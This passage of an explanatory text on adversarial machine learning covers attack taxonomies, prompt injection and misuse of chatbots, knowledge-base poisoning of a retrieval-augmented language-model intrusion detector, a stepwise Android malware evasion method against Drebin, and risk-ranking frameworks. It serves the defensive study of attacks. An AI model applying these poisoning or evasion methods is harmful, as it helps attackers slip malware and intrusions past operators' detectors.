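The schemes also differ in where they record the same fact. Suppose an attacker can send 1,000 queries. Biggio and colleagues would list the answers he receives under knowledge, as feedback. NIST counts query access as a capability. Duddu and colleagues list it separately, as interaction, and use "capability" only for whether the attacker follows the rules of his role. Comparing two attack models by what the attacker can see and do is therefore safer than comparing them by their headings.

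### What changes for generative models

NIST added a fourth kind of harm for generative AI, the misuse violation, because a generative model's user, unlike a spam filter's, may also be the attacker. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons, and some users try to get around these restrictions.

The older categories don't fit well when a user gets a model to do something its developer intended it to refuse. The system stays available, and nobody's private data need leak. The harm falls on somebody outside the system, such as the victim of a weapon, which is a good reason for a separate category. One could still call the attack an integrity violation, because the model doesn't behave as its developer intended.

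NIST lists only one attack under misuse, prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model depart from its instructions. NIST also lists prompt injection under integrity and privacy. Like "clean-label poisoning", the name refers to a method that attackers can use for several goals.

In 2025 Javier Rando and others, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problem is more basic than how to categorise attacks. In the standard problem for image classifiers, the attacker may change each pixel value by a small fixed amount and succeeds if the label is wrong. Both conditions are easy to check. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can write anything, with no natural limit on the change. The attack succeeds if the answer is harmful, but people can disagree about whether it is.

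Both *A*, which measures success, and Φ, which contains the changes the attacker can make, become hard to define in Biggio and Roli's formula for the best attack, and this makes a security evaluation curve hard to draw. A designer can still limit other things, such as the number of queries or the attacker's computation, but such a limit doesn't help her decide whether an answer counts as harmful.

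The argument applies mainly to models that answer open-ended requests. If a generative model acts as a classifier, its answers are still right or wrong, so the goal is as clear as before, and the difficulty is saying what the attacker has changed.

### Poisoned retrieval in an intrusion detector

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, studied such a case. Their detector uses a language model to classify network flows, which are records of the traffic between two computers:

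1. It converts the measurements of a new flow into a text description.
2. It searches a knowledge base for past flows with similar descriptions. Each of these has a label, such as "benign" or the name of a type of attack.
3. The language model reads the retrieved examples and classifies the new flow.

This method of giving a language model relevant documents is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the operator add new examples without retraining the model.

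The attacker in this study can query the detector and add documents to its knowledge base, for instance through an outside feed of threat reports. He adds descriptions of real attacks labelled "benign". If the detector retrieves the five most similar examples, all five may at first be correctly labelled as attacks. After the attacker adds three mislabelled examples that are more similar, the model receives three examples labelled "benign" and two labelled as attacks.

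This attack is hard to classify as causative or exploratory. It doesn't look causative, because the language model's training is over and its parameters never change. It doesn't look exploratory either, because besides disguising his own traffic, the attacker changes the labelled examples that the detector uses to judge everybody's traffic.

Whether the attack is causative depends on what counts as the classifier. If the classifier is the language model alone, the retrieved examples are part of its input, and the attacker has manipulated that input. If it also includes the knowledge base, the labelled examples act as training data, and the attack is causative. Older classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, support this second view. They store their training examples and give each new input the label of the most similar ones, so adding an example to the store influences what they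 have learned.

The second view is also more useful for choosing a defence, because it suggests vetting the labelled examples. But it leaves out a difference in timing. A poisoned email harms a spam filter only after the next retraining, whereas a poisoned document can take effect on the next query. Weekly checks before retraining would therefore come too late. However, the operator can undo the damage by deleting the document.

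Apurba and colleagues call their attack poisoning, and credit NIST with a definition of data poisoning that covers both training data and data used at inference. However, NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI restricts data poisoning to training data. The wider definition fits their attack better, but it removes the old boundary between poisoning and evasion unless it distinguishes stored examples from the input that the attacker wants classified.

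Their most effective defence checks whether a document's label fits its content. The detector represents each description as a list of numbers and compares it with the average for each class. If a document labelled "benign" is closer to the average of an attack class than to the benign average, the detector moves it down the ranking rather than deleting it, so a false alarm does less harm. The defence works because the attacker changes only the label, so the description still looks like an attack.

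The attacker's share of the knowledge base ranged from 1% to 30%. With the defences in place, recovery, measured against the undefended detector on clean data, fell from 1.0 at the lowest share to 0.57 at the highest. The undefended detector was itself weak, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.27 on the same 499 flows without an attack. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and gives every class equal weight. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.68. Apurba and colleagues therefore recommend their system as an addition to ordinary classifiers, not a replacement. The study is better evidence that retrieval creates a new point of attack than it is for using this detector on its own.

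### Seven sets for an attack model

Duddu and colleagues wanted a notation that covers attacks from all parts of the pipeline, and they write an attack model as a list of seven sets. The table shows the least that they think a customer needs in order to copy a model:

| Set | Possible entries | Customer who copies a model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Evasion, poisoning, copying the model, several attacks on privacy, and others | Copying the model |
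| Role | Eight roles, from the owner of the data to the client who uses the model | Client |
| Capability | Honest-but-curious or malicious | Honest-but-curious |
| Optimisation | Adaptive or non-adaptive | Non-adaptive |
| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box, gray-box or white-box, and how detailed the answers are | Black-box, labels only |
| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number or unlimited | A fixed number |
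| Knowledge of the data | How far his data overlap with the training data, and whether he has correct labels for testing his attack | No overlap, no correct labels |

An honest-but-curious attacker does only what his role allows but uses everything he sees. The customer qualifies because he sends ordinary queries.

With NIST's supply chain category, one attack can need two top categories. This notation avoids that by having a separate set for roles. When a backdoor comes from somebody who supplies data, code or a ready-made model, the notation records the supplier under "role" and the harm under "objective".

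But the seven sets leave out the limit on what the attacker may change. An attacker who adds 1% of the documents to a knowledge base would have the same seven entries as one who adds 30%, and so would two evasion attackers with very different limits. Biggio and colleagues' older scheme includes these limits.

### Attackers who work together

An attack model usually describes one attacker. Duddu and colleagues devised their notation to study collusion, in which one attacker uses the results of another's attack. For example, one attacker looking for an input that fools a classifier may send it thousands of queries and throw away most of the answers. Another attacker who wants to copy the classifier could buy those answers.

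They distinguish collusion between a poisoner and a later attacker from collusion between two attackers who both act after training. They predict whether two attacks work together by asking whether the first increases something the second needs. For instance, a copied model gives the next attacker a better surrogate. They used this method to explain the results of 40 earlier papers and then tested five new combinations.

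The clearest result concerns an attacker trying to infer the proportion of men in a model's training data. In a test on celebrity photographs, the attacker had to tell a share of 47.5% from one of 52.5%. Using independently trained surrogate models, the attacker was right 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Copying the surrogates from the target raised this to 98.5% when they had the target's architecture and 96.5% when they had a different one. In three other tests, images that one attacker had reconstructed from the training data helped another carry out a privacy attack, though in one of these tests too many inexact reconstructions reduced the benefit.

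For the fifth combination, Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning a classifier would make it harder to copy. They consider the prediction confirmed, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On a collection of small photographs, the lowest rate of poisoning reduced the copy's accuracy from 86% to 79%, but it also reduced the original's from 87% to 78%, so the copy was still about as accurate as the original. Better evidence is that the two gave the same answer less often, 84% of the time instead of 90%.

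One attacker who carried out both attacks would get the same results in each of these tests, so they show that attacks can strengthen each other, not that attackers actually cooperate. For a designer, the combination of attacks matters more than the number of attackers. Duddu and colleagues note that colluding to buy a copy of the classifier is unnecessary if the attack model already gives the attacker full knowledge of it. Full knowledge doesn't cover collusion with a poisoner, however, because the poisoner changes the classifier itself. To include this case, the designer has to poison the training data and then run the later attack on the resulting classifier.

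## Checking the attack model against real attackers

An attack model can be complete and use all the right terms but still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. Several researchers, some of them at companies that run large classifiers, have criticized much of the published work for this. They say that the attackers in papers often follow rules that no real attacker would have a reason to follow, and that they use methods that nobody has caught a real attacker using.

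### Small changes without a motive

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at papers that defend classifiers against small changes to a correctly classified input, usually an image. Many of these papers gave security as their motive. Gilmer and colleagues replied that most of them studied abstract games with no connection to any particular security problem. To show what the papers had left out, they listed five degrees of freedom an attacker may have:

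- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from an input he didn't choose, and nobody may be able to tell his version from the original.
- Content-preserving change: he also starts from a given input but may change it visibly, as long as the content survives.
- Non-suspicious input: he may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: he may submit anything that contains what he needs, such as malware that still works.
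- Unconstrained input: he may submit anything at all.

Some attack models set a tight limit on pixel changes to represent the requirement that the altered image be indistinguishable from the original. This limit makes sense only if someone gives the attacker an image and would object to a visible change.

One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. He has to alter the video to evade the platform's classifier, which recognises copyrighted streams. His viewers want to see the match for free and don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border. Real streamers do crop the picture, and some film a television screen. Cropping and enlarging a picture moves nearly everything in it, which can change many pixel values by far more than 16/255, the budget in Wang and colleagues' comparison. A classifier that withstood every change within that budget could still miss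 the cropped stream.

In other scenarios, hiding the change helps the attacker only under extra assumptions. Suppose an attacker hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is useful only if the owner is in the room, since otherwise there is nobody to deceive, and if the device does not confirm the command aloud, which would alert the owner anyway.

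They ask researchers who claim a security motive to give at least one convincing example for the rules they study. They exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusions. For instance, limiting the number of words a spammer changes can be realistic, because the message still has to sell something. They also exempt people who study small changes for other reasons, such as to learn how neural networks generalise.

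### What phishers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined the methods attackers use. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Then they asked a well-known security company for data from its deep learning detector for phishing websites.

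In July 2022 alone, experts had to check by hand 9,000 samples that were close to the detector's decision boundary, where its classifications were uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the phishing pages among them to find out why. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades, but nothing to suggest that an attacker had computed a gradient.

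This is good evidence that simple tricks still work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more advanced ones. The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently accepted it. Researchers also can't tell from a finished page how its author arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this, writing that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients", but that nobody can prove it yet. They call for forensic methods that could settle the matter.

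An attacker may need to know little about the detector, as another phishing page shows. Some detectors compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' pages. Security companies had begun to use them by the time Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues studied how people react to pages that evade them, in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023). *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reproduces a fake login page from a real attack, on which the phisher had written Facebook's logo in capital letters and a different font. To do this, the phisher only had to guess that visitors would still take the page for Facebook's, and didn't need the detector's weights, a surrogate model or any queries.

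An anti-phishing contest held in 2021 gives some idea of what attackers do when they can query a detector. The teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries, and the team in third place used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. A criminal who wants a page online quickly might prefer the method that took 608 queries, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes.

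The table compares these attackers with one from the research on images. The third column gives the least that each attack seems to require.

| Attacker | What he changes | What he has to know | Contact with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phisher with the altered logo | Case and font of the logo | What visitors will accept as Facebook | None needed |
| Illegal streamer | Cropping, or filming a screen | That the platform looks for copies | None needed |
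| Contest teams | Content of phishing pages | How phishing pages work | 320 and 608 queries |
| White-box attacker in image research | Every pixel value, slightly | All the classifier's parameters | None needed |

The real attackers know far less than the white-box attacker, but they can change far more. A paper's attack model can therefore overestimate attackers' knowledge while underestimating their capability.

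Real attackers also rarely face a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The upper layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the bottom layer. The system bases its response on several layers and delays it, so a spammer may not learn which action caused a block, or even that a classifier was involved. A designer who tests only the bottom layer and assumes immediate answers is modelling an attacker who gets feedback a real one wouldn't have and doesn't need to get past the other layers.

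Research papers seldom deal with such systems or with the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues still consider the papers' findings significant and see the problem in the research as a whole.

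*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to hide an intrusion.

### When a worst-case test is worth its cost

The main reply to these criticisms is that past attacks don't show the worst that could happen. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence has to withstand attacks that people have yet to develop. Phishers may use old tricks only because they still work. If a designer blocks those tricks, phishers have a reason to learn new ones, and the designer would like to know beforehand how successful the phishers could then be.

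The reply also explains why a designer should compute gradients even if attackers don't. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best one and starts again from there. Its own attack works in much the same way, except that it uses the gradient to decide which changes to try. A tester can therefore use the gradient to quickly find what an attacker might find slowly by trial and error. The number of attempts the attacker needs is important, because one who needs a million may never get that many.

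A worst-case test covers only the changes that the attack model allows. Suppose a designer tests a phishing detector against an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Even if the detector passes, the result doesn't cover a phisher who writes the logo in capitals. Giving the modelled attacker more knowledge doesn't make up for leaving out the changes that real attackers would make.

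Even after a well-chosen test, a designer can waste effort defending against an attack that nobody would choose. Suppose a phisher can either redraw a logo in an hour or spend 100 hours on a surrogate and an optimised attack. A defence that raises the 100 hours to 200 makes no difference, because he would redraw the logo anyway. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want attack models to account for the resources an attack takes, including the attacker's working time. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This conflicts with Barreno and colleagues' rule that it is better to overestimate the attacker. A designer can follow both pieces of advice by deploying a defence against less knowledgeable attackers without claiming that it would stop an informed one.

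Defences against gradient attacks may be hard to justify in network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, that such detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and that many combinations of feature values are impossible in real traffic. It also considers most of these defences to take too many resources for what they achieve. These arguments support the paper's own proposal to do without such a defence, and they would be weaker for a detector that attackers can buy and study privately.

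Retraining may also be enough if attackers don't adapt to the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker whose method doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can collect examples and train the classifier to recognise them. For the phisher's capital letters, this could take less work than making the detector robust to every possible logo.

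The reply is therefore strongest where one success does great harm, where the designer can't easily replace the classifier, or where attackers have the time and money to study it. Running the test is also easier to justify than adopting a defence in response to the result, because the designer runs the test once, whereas adversarial training can reduce accuracy for as long as the classifier is in use.

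### From feature vectors to working programs

Many simulated attacks change a classifier's features directly, but a real attacker has to change an object, such as an email or a program. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Fabio Pierazzi and three co-authors distinguish the problem space, which contains the objects, from the feature space, which contains the numbers the classifier computes from them. An object's features are easy to compute, but working back from features to an object is often impossible, because some feature vectors match many objects and others match none.

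Suppose the toy filter also used the total number of words in an email as a feature. A simulated attack might set the features for "meeting", "report" and "thanks" to 1 but leave the word count at two. The filter could score this vector, but no email could produce it.

Even when a matching object exists, it may come with unintended changes to other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If *x* is the original feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the new object has the features

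x′ = x + δ + η

Suppose a spammer wants his emails to look natural, so he adds only whole sentences from real emails. To get the word "report" into an email, he adds "The report is free to download." The email with "prize" and "free" scores 2.7. It already contains "free", so the sentence adds only "report" and lowers the score to 1.9. The email with "click", "offer" and "cash" scores 0.2, and the sentence adds both "free" and "report", which raises the score to 0.9. An attacker therefore can't tell whether an addition will help without looking at the object he is adding it to.

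Pierazzi and colleagues state four constraints that the designer of any problem-space attack should define. They also built an attack that hides malicious Android apps from Drebin, the linear malware detector:

| Constraint | Question | Answer for the Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What can the attacker change in the object? | He adds code from harmless apps and removes nothing |
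| Preserved semantics | What must the object still do? | The app behaves as before, because the added code never runs |
| Plausibility | Would it look genuine to a person who inspects it? | Nearly all the added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Could simple cleaning undo the attack? | Tools that delete unused code can't easily tell that this code never runs |

An earlier attack on Android detectors does not meet the last of these requirements. It added entries such as permissions to the file that describes an app. The app still worked, but a program that looks for unused permissions could remove the added ones.

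The new attack inserts its code behind a condition that is always false. The attacker writes the condition so that a tool that reads the program without running it can hardly work out the result. The attack has these steps:

1. Find the 500 features that Drebin treats as the strongest signs of a harmless app. For each, cut up to five pieces of code with that feature out of harmless apps, together with everything that the code needs.
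2. Put each piece into a nearly empty app to see which other features come with it. Discard pieces that would make an app look more malicious overall.
3. For a given malicious app, rank the pieces by how much they would lower its score, counting only features that it doesn't already have.
4. Add pieces from the top of the ranking to bring the score below the threshold.

In experiments with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues produced an evasive version of every piece of malware they tried. These versions evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin with more even weights, and each took only a few minutes to produce on average. They conclude that criminals could realistically sell such evasion as a service.

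Spreading a detector's weights evenly across features protects it best if each feature change takes the attacker some effort. In real programs, a single added piece of code can bring many features with it for almost no extra effort, so Pierazzi and colleagues find that a limit on the number of changed features is less meaningful for attacks on them.

The attacker in this experiment is still unusually well informed and knows Drebin's training data, features and weights. The attack also targets only detectors that examine an app without running it. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the modified apps worked by installing and starting them on a simulated phone, which doesn't test every function. The experiment refutes the idea that evasion stops working once the attacker has to produce a real program, but it doesn't show that criminals use this method.

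### What practitioners worry about

People who build classifiers for a living might know which attacks matter. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning, whom they recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and among their university's alumni. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The researchers asked the eight who had worked with neural networks which kind of attack on such networks they thought most fitting. Five chose poisoning, two chose manipulated inputs and one chose reverse engineering the model.

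The professionals' concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from 12 people and several comparisons. The academic half of the study was 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who tried two exercises, including poisoning a chatbot. Their questionnaire was about the exercises and about learning, so we can't use the study to determine whether researchers and professionals disagree about real attackers.

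The preference for poisoning does fit a wider pattern. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, a review of earlier studies, reports that most research on attacks is about evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. It also finds that researchers tend to study single models, whereas companies use models as parts of larger systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same gap between research and practice by comparing the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI.

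However, practitioners' worries don't show what attackers do. The review cites a study by Boenisch and others in which almost two thirds of the practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the attacks it mentioned, including evasion and poisoning. Kakkad and colleagues report that the study had 72 participants.

A practitioner may also dismiss an attack for several reasons. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked people whether they considered particular threats relevant and why. Its categories for their answers include never having encountered the threat, having no sensitive data, thinking another threat more likely, leaving the responsibility to others and not understanding the scenario. A designer who uses such a survey has to look at the reasons as well as the ratings, because having no sensitive data is a good reason to give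 privacy attacks a low priority but not understanding the scenario isn't.

### Ranking attack scenarios by likelihood and harm

A designer who can't test every scenario needs to decide which to test first. *FRAME*, by Avishag Shapira and two colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, ranks attacks by how feasible they are on a particular system, how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments, and how much harm they would do.

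The system's owner first chooses an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire. Some questions ask how easily this attacker could do what an attack requires, for example change the training data. Others ask how serious each kind of harm would be. Each answer becomes a number between 0 and 1. The score for an attack is then

S = min(10 × L × I, 10), where L = 1 − (1 − F_d R_d)(1 − F_p R_p)

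*L* is the likelihood that the attack succeeds, and *I* is its impact, which grows with the number and severity of the harms. *F* is feasibility, and *R* is the success rate in earlier research. The letter d stands for digital attacks, such as sending a file, and p stands for physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. If a purely digital attack has a feasibility of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.8, *L* is 0.72. The score is then 7.2 if the impact is 1, and 3.6 if the impact is 0.5.

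To get *F*, the method multiplies the answers for everything the attack requires, so each additional difficulty lowers the result. It then takes the logarithm of the results and rescales them to run from 0 for the least feasible attack to 1 for the most feasible. It also sets the score to zero if the attacker lacks something essential. For example, a white-box attack gets zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings, and an attack that needs confidence scores gets zero if the attacker sees only decisions.

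One of the six systems on which Shapira and colleagues tried the method is a classifier that looks for malicious emails. The attacker is an outsider who can send emails and see whether they arrive, much like the spammers who attack the toy filter. These attacks came out on top:

| Attack | Security violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vary a malicious email until a version gets through | Integrity | 7.48 |
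| Plan an evasion attack on a surrogate trained on similar public data | Integrity | 6.87 |
| Plan an evasion attack on a surrogate trained on the classifier's own training data | Integrity | 6.48 |
| Reconstruct training emails from the classifier's decisions | Privacy | 6.22 |
| Find out whether a particular email was in the training data | Privacy | 4.47 |

The ranking looks sensible. An attacker who sees only whether his emails arrive will probably start by varying them, and he can find public data more easily than the company's data. Privacy attacks ranked higher than they did for most of the other systems because email is sensitive and the company has to comply with privacy regulations. No availability attack is in the top five, and the system's owners agreed with this because people quickly notice a disruption.

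The evidence that *FRAME*'s scores are accurate is weaker than the ratings suggest. The owners saw the highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed that these were the greatest risks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also discussed the results as a group and filled in a joint questionnaire. For the email classifier, they gave the ranking 9 out of 10 for accuracy overall, and the five individual attacks an average of 8.8 for accuracy and 8.6 for relevance. Neither the owners nor the experts made their own ranking before seeing *FRAME*'s, so they may have agreed with a plausible list that they would not have written themselves. The validation also didn't compare the scores with attacks that later took place.

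The success rates also have problems. A language model extracted them from published papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. When the collection has no close match for a system, the method uses less similar experiments. If the attackers in the experiments had unrealistic powers, the resulting scores will be unrealistic too.

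The scores are also more useful for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing systems. Because of the stretching, the most feasible attack always gets a feasibility of 1, even on a system where every attack is difficult. A proposed extension for defences is also flawed, because it multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate after adversarial training. If an attack succeeded 80% of the time both before and after the training, its score would still fall by a fifth.

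For the email classifier, the most important gap is the number of queries. The top attack consists of sending many versions of an email, but the questionnaire has no question about how many the attacker could send before somebody noticed. The experts recommended adding one. The owner could also look through her mail logs for senders who repeatedly vary a blocked email, which would give her some idea of how often anybody tries the attack. The formula estimates only whether an attempt would succeed.
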